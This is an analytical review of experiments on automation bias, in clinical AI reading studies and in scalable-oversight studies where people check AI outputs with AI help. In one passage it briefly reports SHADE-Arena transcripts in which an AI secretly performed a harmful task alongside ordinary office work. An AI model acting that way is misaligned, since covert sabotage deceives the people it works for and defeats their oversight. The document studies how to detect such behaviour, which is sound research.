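*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), an early dermatology study, shows how human and AI errors overlap. It recorded dermatologists' answers about possible melanomas before they saw a classifier's answers. On average, both were right on 55% of cases and both were wrong on 8%. Only the classifier was right on 27%, and only the dermatologist on 10%. Unaided dermatologists were therefore right on about 67% of the cases the classifier got right and about 56% of those it got wrong.

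In Küper and colleagues' study, accuracy after the advice was 26.5 points lower where the AI was wrong than where it was right, but 16.3 points of that gap existed before anyone saw the advice. A study without unaided answers could have reported the whole 26.5 points as evidence of automation bias, when the conditional loss was 7.1 points.

The researchers chose the five images with wrong advice at random to prevent this problem. Random selection makes two groups equally difficult on average over many draws, but a single draw of five images can easily be uneven. The dermatologists probably all saw wrong advice on the same five images, which happened to be hard. If each had received wrong advice on a different random set, a difference of 16 points would be very unlikely with more than 5,000 judgments.

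In the radiography study, by contrast, unaided participants did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong (62.3% correct) than on those it got right (49.2%). After participants saw the AI's verdict, their accuracy rose on the examinations it got right and fell on those it got wrong. These changes added up to 18.2 points, but the two final accuracies differed by only 5.1 points. Comparing the final accuracies without the unaided answers would have made the AI's influence look much smaller than it was.

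### A trial that ran the AI silently

When the task is to name a disease, some hard cases point towards one particular wrong answer, so an AI and a doctor may make the same mistake independently.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. A computer randomly assigned 140 consultations to an AI copilot and 120 to no assistance. The copilot listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the unassisted consultations, it still produced suggestions, but the doctor didn't see them.

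The copilot's main suggestion was wrong in 51 assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (56.9%). The suggestion was also wrong in 47 unassisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 19 of those (40.4%). At the unassisted rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have occurred anyway, so the 56.9% figure alone overstates how much doctors over-relied on the copilot.

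The excess is 16.4 points. Cusacovich and colleagues estimated it at 17.0 points after adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +36.8; P = .09). The result is therefore compatible with no effect and with a very large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the trial would have needed about 140 consultations with a wrong suggestion in each arm, nearly three times as many as it had. It would have needed even more than that because each doctor and case appears repeatedly.

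With so many possible diagnoses, matching a wrong suggestion is also not the same as losing a right answer. The published totals allow a rough estimate of the conditional loss:

| | Assisted | Unassisted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All correct first diagnoses | 79 of 140 | 61 of 120 |
| First diagnosis matched a correct suggestion | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 47 of 73 (64.4%) |
| Correct first diagnoses left over, where the suggestion was wrong | 6 of 51 (11.8%) | 14 of 47 (29.8%) |

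The last row comes from subtraction, on the assumption that whenever the copilot was right, the doctors' correct first diagnoses were the ones that matched it. On that assumption, the doctors lost 18 points when the copilot was wrong, with a standard error of at least 8, and gained 17.6 points when it was right. They moved towards the copilot by about the same amount in both cases, which gives no sign that they could tell when it was wrong.

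The trial's main result still favoured the copilot. Doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and the adjusted share of lists that contained the correct one rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with the copilot. A doctor who put the copilot's wrong suggestion first could still list the right disease second. The paper lists Medsys AI, the copilot's manufacturer, among its authors' affiliations.

The silent arm is an imperfect control. The copilot worked from the conversation, so a doctor who suspected the wrong disease and asked about it could have led the copilot to suggest that disease. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the doctor's influence on the AI. Comparing the two arms removes much of this effect, but the conversations differed between arms because doctors who saw the copilot's questions could ask them. The copilot was wrong about equally often in both arms (36% of assisted consultations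 and 39% of unassisted ones), which is reassuring, but the cases it got wrong may still have been harder in one arm.

Cusacovich and colleagues also ranked cases by difficulty, measured by how often unassisted doctors got them right. The copilot appeared to raise accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter and to lower it by 7.7 points in the easiest. These estimates are probably too extreme. Each case had only about three unassisted consultations, so some cases ended up in the hardest quarter by chance, and assisted doctors would have done better on them even with a useless copilot. The opposite happens in the easiest quarter. The researchers treat these results only as a source of hypotheses.

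### Real AI errors on the same cases

The clearest evidence that an AI's mistakes can mislead experienced clinicians comes from a small eye-tracking experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same mammograms six weeks later with a commercial detection program. The researchers chose the cases to include 14 cancers that the program missed and 14 cancer-free mammograms that it wrongly marked.

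Readers made more omission errors with AI on the cancers that the program missed. Their median sensitivity, the share of these cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so many of the cancers they missed with AI were ones readers could detect without it. Their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 against 0.47), which is consistent with a less thorough search.

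By contrast, readers did better with the program on the cancer-free mammograms that it wrongly marked. Their specificity, the share of these mammograms they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did with the program. The program had marked three areas on that mammogram but gave them scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. These low scores may have reassured the readers. If so, the program's output helped them even though the study counted it as wrong.

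Combining the misses and false alarms into one assistant-wrong group would have hidden most of this. If the medians are treated as averages, accuracy on the 28 cases falls only from about 46% to 39%.

Both changes could also have happened because readers became less inclined to call women back for tests, which would make them detect fewer cancers and clear more healthy women. The program could cause this shift by making readers more relaxed about anything it leaves unmarked. But every reader worked without AI first and with it second, so the shift could also come from having done the test before. The FDA's cross-over design avoids this problem by varying the order. A drop of 32 points is large for a practice effect, but with ten readers and 14 missed cancers, its exact size is very uncertain.

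False alarms did harm readers' judgments in a similar experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers judged 20 cases with and without an AI that looks for aneurysms (bulges in weakened blood vessels). Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as harmless variations in artery shape. The table shows how often readers correctly rated the false-alarm cases as unremarkable.

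| Readers | Without AI | With AI's false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

The three groups were about equally accurate without the AI, so the later differences reflect how they responded to it. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could not show that experience changes how readers respond to AI, because its very experienced radiologists might have done better on the difficult images even without suggestions. However, each row here represents only a few people, and experience did not protect the screening readers from the AI's misses.

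The causal half of premise 2 is therefore probably true, but the size of the loss varies widely. In studies that also measured performance without AI, estimates range from about 5 points among radiographers to 32 points for missed cancers and 40 points for inexperienced readers of brain scans, though some groups did no worse or improved. *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies the evidence of harm from over-reliance as a signal from single or weakly designed studies, whereas the evidence that AI helps radiologists find breast cancer includes a randomised trial with 105,934 women. The evidence of harm is weaker partly because researchers cannot ethically give patients' doctors wrong advice on purpose.

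### Planted errors, natural errors and baselines

An error can be planted, meaning the researchers put it into the AI's output, or natural, meaning a working AI made it by itself. A study can combine either kind with a baseline, and these choices have different trade-offs.

| Design choice | What it gains | What it loses | Used by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors | Researchers control the number of errors and can assign them to cases at random | The errors may be more or less believable than real ones, and are usually too frequent | Dratsch and colleagues, Küper and colleagues |
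| Natural errors | The errors look like those that clinicians will meet in practice | They tend to fall on hard cases, and belong to one version of one product | Rainey and colleagues, Taib and colleagues |
| The same person judges the same case with and without AI | Differences in case difficulty and personal skill drop out | Memory, practice or commitment to a first answer can affect the second judgment | Rainey and colleagues, Küper and colleagues, Taib and colleagues |
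| A separate arm in which the AI runs silently | Nobody has to answer twice, and it works when the AI's output depends on the conversation | It needs more participants, and the AI may not fail on the same cases in both arms | Cusacovich and colleagues |

Researchers who plant errors can also show the same case to some clinicians with correct advice and to others with wrong advice, which holds difficulty constant. They still need a third group that gets no advice to measure the harm from wrong advice.

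Planted errors may not resemble the errors a real AI makes. If researchers choose the cases at random, some errors fall on obvious cases that a real AI would get right, and clinicians can easily reject them. The experiment would then understate the danger. If researchers instead write the most tempting wrong answers they can think of, the experiment may overstate it.

The frequency of AI errors is also a problem. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 written cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong, and the clinicians learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct. The frequent errors and the feedback should have made them suspicious, and they did reject 16.5%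 of the correct recommendations, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748).

The experiment had no unassisted baseline, so we can't tell how much of that half was due to the AI. Some of the clinicians might have reached the same wrong conclusions alone, as the Madrid doctors did in 40% of the unassisted consultations where the copilot was wrong. Others might have accepted any plausible recommendation on a case they could not diagnose, whether it came from an AI or a textbook. Testing the first possibility would require a group that diagnoses the cases without help, and testing the second would require a group that sees the same recommendations attributed to a different source.

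Natural errors need a baseline even more, because the cases an AI gets wrong on its own tend to be difficult. A study can provide one by having each clinician judge half of the cases with the AI and half without, and swapping the halves for other clinicians. Nobody sees a case twice, so memory cannot affect the result, and every case gets both assisted and unassisted judgments. This design needs more clinicians, because the comparison on any one case is between different people.

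## What oversight experiments show when the assistant is wrong

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a chatbot scored about 10 points higher on difficult multiple-choice questions than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than people alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggested that people probably did well partly because they answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, while those that ended in a wrong one averaged 5.6. The difference was larger in a replication.

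This is weak evidence about what people were doing, because hard questions also lead to long conversations. There was also no such difference on reading-comprehension questions. The suggestion still matters for premise 3, which holds that people who evaluate AI outputs with an AI assistant show the same pattern as in the clinical studies, doing better overall but worse where the assistant is wrong. Someone who defers whenever they don't know the answer can outperform the chatbot overall without catching any errors outside their own knowledge.

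### Nine kinds of help with fact-checking

The experiment by Jain and colleagues comes closest to the ordinary work of rating a model's output. Its sentences came from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The fact-checker's output also included a percentage confidence, and the researchers varied which parts of the output raters saw. They tested nine versions against no help, with about 72 raters for each.

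The table gives accuracy on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. "No clear change" means the difference from unassisted raters was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
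| Quotations and reasoning, no verdicts (two versions) | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Overall verdict only | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Lower | No clear change |
| Two opposing fact-checks ("debate") | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

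The 45% figure is calculated. If raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts scored 86% on the 60.5% of sentences where the verdict was right, they must have scored about 45% on the others to average 69.8%. The help therefore raised accuracy by about 15 points when the fact-checker was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. On the fact-checker's errors, these raters did worse than random guessing between "accurate" and "inaccurate". Overall, they were 2.5 points more accurate than unassisted raters, but the difference was not statistically significant.

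The table's unassisted figure, which comes from the paper's appendix, also resolves the earlier discrepancy. It is consistent with the two split scores, so the 69.3% in a chart caption is probably a mistake, and search results with quotations raised overall accuracy by 6.0 points, not 4.0.

Jain and colleagues conclude that raters over-rely on the assistant when they see its overall verdict together with its reasoning or a confidence score. The evidence is strong for verdicts with reasoning, whether or not a confidence score is included (p < .001 for both). It is much weaker for a verdict with only a confidence score (p = .042), because one such result among nine comparisons could easily occur by chance. At least one version that the researchers count as harmless only just missed significance. Harm may therefore increase gradually as the help becomes more leading, rather than jumping when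 reasoning or a confidence score is added to the verdict.

The statistical tests also account for differences between raters but not between sentences. The fact-checker was wrong on only about 110 of the 280 sentences, so the size of the loss on a new set of errors is less certain than the p-values suggest.

Only the version that showed search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy, possibly because raters who saw nothing else had to reach their own conclusion. Accuracy was also slightly higher on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, but if the standard error was similar to those for the other versions, the true effect on these sentences could still be a loss of about 6 points.

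There is also less evidence that quotations are better overall than the fuller versions. Raters who saw search results and quotations did significantly better than those who saw a verdict with confidence or a debate, but not significantly better than any other group. The experiment does show that two kinds of help with fairly similar overall accuracy, 73.3% and 69.8%, can differ by about 19 points in accuracy on the cases the assistant gets wrong.

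The debate version gave raters two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This made no clear difference to accuracy in either group of sentences, and neither did search results alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the help. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest version, and the model had no training in arguing for both sides. Raters can't be misled by help they ignore, so the lack of a drop in accuracy counts in favour of the help only if it also does some good.

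### Better pay and more practice

Raters might follow a wrong verdict because they have little reason to check it. To test this, Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Unassisted raters with the bonus did better on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without the bonus), though the difference was barely significant.

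Even with the bonus, raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on the fact-checker's errors than unassisted raters with the same bonus, and the estimated loss was larger than before. The assisted raters did this work a week later than the unassisted ones, which makes the exact size of the loss less reliable. Search results with quotations again caused no significant loss, but they no longer produced a significant overall gain.

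Jain and colleagues ran a third wave of experiments with the same pool of raters, who had by then done more fact-checking. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Search results with quotations no longer helped. Raters who saw everything, including the verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than the unassisted raters. Showing the same material without the confidence score made no significant difference.

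The researchers did not split these results by whether the verdict was right, but the overall fall puts a limit on the loss. The fact-checker was wrong on 39.5% of the sentences, so:

0.605G − 0.395L = −4.1 points

If the help did no harm where the verdict was right, G is at least zero and L is at least 10 points. If the help still added 13 points, as it had in the earlier wave, L would be about 30 points. L is probably between these two figures, because better raters have less to gain from a correct verdict.

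These better raters also have more correct answers that help could turn wrong, which may explain why help that had been roughly neutral became harmful. The clinical evidence on skill was more encouraging, since the very experienced readers in the brain-scan experiment did no worse when the AI raised a false alarm. But years of specialist training are hard to compare with a few more hours of paid fact-checking. Jain and colleagues also did not randomly assign the practice, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters leaving the pool.

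### Two suggested answers to hard questions

Xu and colleagues tested whether these findings extend beyond fact-checking. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including science questions, questions about long texts, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. They chose the items on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The main analysis covers 122 of these items. GPT-5-mini's own answer, the most common one in 20 attempts, was right on 46 and wrong on 76.

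| | AI right (46 items) | AI wrong (76 items) | All 122 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unassisted | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| With two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Change | +17.4 points | +5.3 points | +9.9 points |

The AI was right on 37.7% of the items and wrong on 62.3%, so the gains on the two groups combine to give the overall gain: 0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 = 9.9 points. Each item received three answers with help and three without, so these gains amount to 24 more correct answers on the items the AI got right and 12 more on the items it got wrong. A third of the improvement therefore came on items the AI got wrong, although Xu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to people adopting its correct suggestions.

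The gain of 5.3 points has a 95% confidence interval of −2.2 to +12.7, so a large loss on these items is unlikely. In the fact-checking experiment, raters who saw reasoning and verdicts lost about 16 points.

Xu and colleagues put more weight on the contrast between the two groups of items, but that contrast is uncertain. The gain is significant in one group and not in the other, which does not show that the two gains differ significantly. They differ by 12.1 points, and the published intervals imply a standard error of about 7 points if the two estimates are independent. The help may have been about equally useful on both groups, or useful almost only on the items the AI got right.

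The researchers also report that people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who adopted it were right 22.0% of the time, and those who rejected it 28.9%. But people who reject a suggestion may know more about the subject or be looking at an easier question, so this gap does not measure the harm from adopting a wrong suggestion. Both groups also did better than the unassisted people, who were right on 19.3% of these items. People saw two suggestions, so they could adopt a "wrong" one and still answer correctly, which further complicates scoring the assistant.

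Some people were probably misled. In the larger set of 191 low-confidence items, Xu and colleagues found 15 where both suggestions were wrong, most assisted people answered incorrectly, and most unassisted people answered correctly. Several were tedious, such as deeply nested true-or-false expressions, and others required a sense of humour, such as choosing the best caption for a cartoon. But each item had about three answers per condition, so some majorities would reverse by chance.

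The unassisted baseline also has a weakness, because people in this group could search the internet and even use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. If some of them consulted a chatbot that made the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini, the baseline included some of the harm the comparison was meant to detect.

Only 17 of the 122 items asked people to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously, which is the task most like oversight. Six of these were transcripts from SHADE-Arena, in which an AI did ordinary office work and sometimes also secretly carried out a harmful task. Accuracy on those six rose from 22% to 44% with the suggestions. Xu and colleagues noticed that a warning from the assistant sometimes made people reconsider a transcript they would otherwise have dismissed as harmless. Six transcripts with three answers each are far too few to support a general conclusion,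 but the suggestions may be especially useful when people's first instinct is to trust the behaviour they are judging.

A second kind of help broke each question into smaller ones, asked people about the parts where the AI was unsure, and had the AI combine everything into a final answer. Accuracy was 35.8% on questions the AI had originally answered correctly and 20.5% on those it had answered incorrectly, and neither figure differed significantly from unassisted accuracy. Xu and colleagues see the lack of a contrast between the help's effects on the two groups of questions as a sign of less over-reliance. But like the debate version of the fact-checker, this help had no clear benefit in either group, so there was no clear gain that could have differed between them.

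### Checking a model that is usually right

In the experiments so far, the assistant was wrong on around 40% or more of the items. Recchia and colleagues studied a situation closer to everyday use, in which people know that the model is right most of the time. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, a little-known artificial language. Participants gave a first answer, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model's guess, recorded before the experiment, was right on three and wrong on one.

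People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversation, but they would have reached 75% by accepting every guess the model made.

Participants did much worse on the questions the model had guessed wrong. Each person saw one such question, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) answered it correctly after the conversation. Their overall accuracy implies that they were right on about 82% of the other questions. If their first answers were equally accurate on both kinds of question, the conversation raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points where the model's guess was right and lowered it by about 17 where it was wrong. This resembles the clinical pattern of a substantial gain overall and a loss on the AI's errors, but the 17-point estimate depends on the assumption of equal initial accuracy.

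The participants' stated probabilities are more direct evidence that the model influenced them. When its guess was wrong, they moved towards it by an average of 0.80 on a log-odds scale, enough to take someone from 50% to about 69% sure of the wrong answer. When the guess was right, the average shift would take the same person to about 82% sure of the right answer, so participants distinguished between right and wrong guesses to some extent.

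Recchia and colleagues read the conversations of the 72 people who had resisted a wrong guess. In 20 of them, the chatbot's arguments had supported the correct answer, so calling it "wrong" in those cases is questionable. In another 40, people had noticed contradictions in the chatbot's replies, worked out the answer from information in them, or both. The other 12 included people who seemed to have entered the opposite of the answer they intended and people who had learned nothing useful. Cross-examination can therefore expose errors, but Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model whose mistakes were consistent.

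Half of the participants also read arguments for both possible answers before the conversation began. They were significantly more accurate than the others on the questions the model had guessed wrong (p < .001). Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the improvement from first answer to last did not differ significantly between the groups. These results are compatible because the model guessed wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so an advantage of 16 points on those questions alone would raise overall accuracy by only 4 points.

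Arguments for both sides may therefore be a useful safeguard that researchers could easily miss if they measured only overall accuracy. The evidence is preliminary, since the researchers had not planned to compare accuracy on those questions alone. The arguments also made people move less towards the model's guess in general, and did not significantly improve their ability to tell right guesses from wrong ones. People who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because they were less confident in a model that was usually right.

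In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more opportunity to find the model's mistakes. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions each over several weeks. The freelancers gave a first estimate, read an answer written by GPT-4 (right 75% of the time), gave a second estimate, and then did about 20 minutes of online research before giving a final one. They were not allowed to use other AI systems.

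On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened later in the study, when the researchers offered $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A long answer contains many claims, and people may have become more confident in its conclusion each time they confirmed one.

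Another explanation is that the questions GPT-4 gets wrong may also have convincing but false material about them online, so a person who had never seen GPT-4's answer might become confident in the same mistake. Comparing people who research the same questions with and without the AI's answer would separate these explanations. The study included ten people who worked without any AI, but Recchia and colleagues recruited them separately and did not assign them at random.

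Those ten were right 73% of the time, against 74% for the freelancers who saw only GPT-4's answer. Seeing the answer could still have affected accuracy. GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, so overall accuracy would stay the same if people lost three points on its errors for every point they gained elsewhere. A group of ten is also too small to rule out a difference of several points in either direction. Two of the ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers with AI help, and two others scored below 60%.

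Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Their overall accuracy was 73%, no better than the accuracy of those without it. Both groups moved equally far towards GPT-4's wrong answers, but people with the list moved less towards its right ones. The quality of the questions may have been part of the problem, since experts judged that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

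In *Confirmation Bias*, the published version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say these null results apply only to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. The experiments do show that time, money and access to independent sources are not always enough to stop people from becoming more confident in a model's mistakes.

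### Court documents, where the gains outweighed the losses

Worledge and colleagues' experiment with law students is the clearest case of an assistant that was worth using despite some over-reliance. The students reviewed requests for default judgment, which a court can grant when someone sued over a debt does not respond. Assisted students were 5.3 points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, every form of help slowed raters down.

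The assisted students were also slightly more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, although the difference was not statistically significant. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and their loss from over-reliance was spread across the requirements.

The assistant made too few mistakes to measure this loss precisely. Its published accuracy ranges from 87% to 98% depending on the requirement, which implies about 100 wrong recommendations among the 1,428 judgments made with its help. At an error rate of about 7%, a 20-point loss on the judgments where the assistant was wrong would lower overall accuracy by only 1.5 points. The favourable overall result is therefore compatible with either a small or a fairly large loss on those judgments.

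For a court, overall accuracy also matters less than whether reviewers notice real defects. Five of the requirements had at least one defective case. With the assistant, students caught a larger share of defects on three of these, the same share on one and a smaller share on one. The share fell from 68% to 63%, a difference of one case, on the requirement to prove the debtor's address. It rose most, from 61% to 94%, for requests for more money than the original complaint allowed. These results are reassuring, but each of the five requirements had only 6 to 32 defective cases.

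This assistant gave verdicts, reasons and citations, much like the version of the fact-checker that caused a large loss. The outcomes may have differed because this assistant's work was easier to check. A student who clicks on a citation can see whether the complaint states the date of the last payment, which often answers the question, but a quotation from a website may be unreliable, incomplete or only partly relevant. The students also had 80 minutes of in-person training, and the researchers did not restrict the experiment to cases on which the assistant had low confidence. Any of these differences could have reduced the harm, and the two experiments cannot separate their effects.

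Court staff may not do as well as the students. They spend about four minutes on a case, whereas the students had up to ten, so they have less time to open the citations. Each student also reviewed only 12 cases, and Worledge and colleagues note that over-reliance could develop over weeks or months of use. They plan a year-long study with the court.

### Which results show a loss

The experiments support different conclusions about what happened on the assistant's errors:

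| Kind of help | Result where the assistant was wrong | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-check with reasoning and verdicts | Loss | Strong: significantly worse than unassisted raters, with or without a bonus |
| Overall verdict with confidence | Loss | Weak: barely significant among nine comparisons |
| Full fact-check with confidence, practised raters | Loss | Indirect: follows from the overall fall unless the help also did harm where the verdict was right |
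| Conversation with GPT-3.5 | Loss | Moderate: people moved towards wrong answers, but the loss in accuracy is a rough estimate |
| GPT-4's answer followed by online research | Greater confidence in wrong answers | Moderate: the research itself may have been misleading |
| Court-document assistant | Small loss | Weak: few errors, spread over seven requirements |
| Search results with quotations | Missing gain | Moderate: a small loss remains possible |
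| Two suggested answers | Missing gain | Moderate: a large loss is unlikely |
| Search results only, debate, or smaller questions | Neither a loss nor a clear benefit | Weak: people may have ignored some of the help |

A missing gain means that the help clearly improved performance on the cases the assistant got right but did not clearly change it on the cases the assistant got wrong. The benefit of reading arguments for both sides came from comparing two groups who both had the chatbot's help, so it is compatible with the evidence that GPT-3.5 can mislead people.

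Premise 3 is therefore true of some kinds of help but not others. The best evidence of a loss on the assistant's errors comes from raters who saw a conclusion and the reasoning behind it. But that help did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, partly because Jain and colleagues tested it on sentences where the fact-checker was wrong about 40% of the time. The full clinical pattern, a clear overall gain alongside such a loss, appears in the conversations with GPT-3.5 and in the court-document experiment, where the size of the loss is much less certain.

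## What counts as a correct or incorrect assistant

Premise 4 is that researchers can score the assistant as right or wrong on each case. This is simple in a reader study, because the AI suggests one category for a mammogram and researchers can check it against an independent standard. An assistant in oversight may give several pieces of help at once, and may give different help to the next person who asks. Often nobody has a trusted answer to score it against.

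### Help with several parts

Jain and colleagues sorted their sentences by whether the fact-checker's final verdict was right. They acknowledge this limitation, because the fact-checker can find sound evidence and still reach a wrong verdict. The problem is greatest for raters who saw only search results and quotations, and never the verdict used to sort their answers. These raters showed a small, non-significant improvement on sentences where the verdict was wrong. That result could be an average of some raters doing worse after reading misleading quotations and others doing better after reading good ones.

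A verdict can also be right by accident. The fact-checker splits a sentence into claims and rates the sentence accurate only if it accepts every claim. Suppose a sentence contains one true claim and one false claim, and the fact-checker rejects the true one and accepts the false one. Its verdict on the sentence, "inaccurate", is right even though it was wrong about both claims.

A single label is even less informative for longer outputs. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI that produced a multi-step plan and a draft. A sensible plan can lead to a poor draft, and a draft may be usable even if the plan was based on a wrong assumption about what the person wanted.

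### Scoring a critique

The obvious solution is to score the parts. When the assistant's help is a critique, meaning a list of flaws in another model's output, each point has one of three outcomes:

- **Real flaw found:** the critique describes a flaw that is there.
- **Real flaw missed:** the output has a flaw that the critique leaves out.
- **False flaw raised:** the critique describes a flaw that is not there.

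McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, made similar distinctions when they tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. They asked paid programmers whether each critique caught a particular known bug, whether it left out any severe problem, and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints. They separated these qualities because a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim may be more useful than one that makes two accurate but minor points.

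An invented example shows why a single label of "correct" or "incorrect" leaves out information about the assistant. An AI writes a program that should open files only from one permitted folder. The program has two flaws: users can trick it into opening files outside that folder, and it crashes if the file name is empty. The assistant's critique describes the security flaw correctly, leaves out the crash, and wrongly claims that the program never closes its files. It correctly recommends rejecting the program. One hundred programmers review the program without the critique, and another hundred review it with the critique. The table gives the number in each group who judged each point correctly.

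| Point | Assistant's help | Alone | With the critique | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security flaw | Real flaw found | 40 | 85 | +45 |
| Crash | Real flaw missed | 55 | 30 | −25 |
| Closing files | False flaw raised | 95 | 60 | −35 |
| Whether to reject the program | Right verdict | 70 | 90 | +20 |

If researchers score the critique by its verdict, this case is assistant-correct and shows a gain of 20 points. If they count any critique with an invented flaw as wrong, the case is assistant-wrong and shows a loss of −20 points. Neither rule shows that the critique made programmers worse at judging two of the three points. That may not matter to a company that needs only an accept-or-reject decision, but it matters a lot if the programmers' comments go back to the model as feedback, because the model would then learn to fix a problem that never existed.

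In the real experiment, programmers with CriticGPT's help similarly wrote more comprehensive critiques than programmers working alone, but also included more invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues had filled in the assisted programmers' forms with CriticGPT's comments in advance. These programmers often deleted comments but less often added their own. They may therefore have been better at removing false flaws than at noticing flaws CriticGPT had missed, although there may also have been little left to add.

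Missed bugs and invented bugs also trade off against each other. Longer critiques were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would help raters most. A study that counts only the real flaws found will favour the longest critiques.

Newer work also treats invented flaws as a separate problem. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Adding a second check on the problems its verifier raises greatly reduced the number of invented ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial of AI-written reviews at the AI conference AAAI-26. Some respondents valued the reviews for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed. Respondents also reported factual errors and misreadings, and worried that these could mislead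 decision-makers.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) also requires critiques of video captions to explain how to fix each error. To test how much each quality matters, the researchers used language models to introduce one type of error at a time into good human critiques. Oversight researchers could do the same with the critiques that evaluators read, then measure the conditional loss separately for missed flaws and false ones. They would not have to wait for an assistant to make one kind of mistake without the other.

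### A different answer on the next run

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Recchia and colleagues sorted their conversations by whether the model had been right when they asked it beforehand for a single letter, A or B. Participants then talked to the model live, and could reset the conversation or regenerate a reply. They were right in 72 of the 192 conversations where the model's earlier answer was wrong, but in 20 of those 72 the live model had supported the correct answer.

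Without those 20 conversations, participants resisted a wrong assistant in 52 of 172 cases, or 30.2% instead of 37.5%. But this correction lowers the rate too much, because the researchers closely read only the successful conversations. If the live model also supported the correct answer in 20 of the 120 unsuccessful ones, the rate would be 52 of 152, or 34.2%. A full correction would require reading all 768 conversations, including those where the stored answer was right but the live model supported the wrong one.

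Sorting by the live answer creates a different problem, because it can make evaluators' skill look like a benefit of the assistant. A skilled questioner may get the right answer from a model that would have given someone else the wrong one, so the assistant-correct group would contain more of the skilled evaluators. Sorting by the stored answer avoids this bias because participants can't influence that answer, but it puts some people who received good help into the assistant-wrong group. Studies of conversational assistants should probably report both splits.

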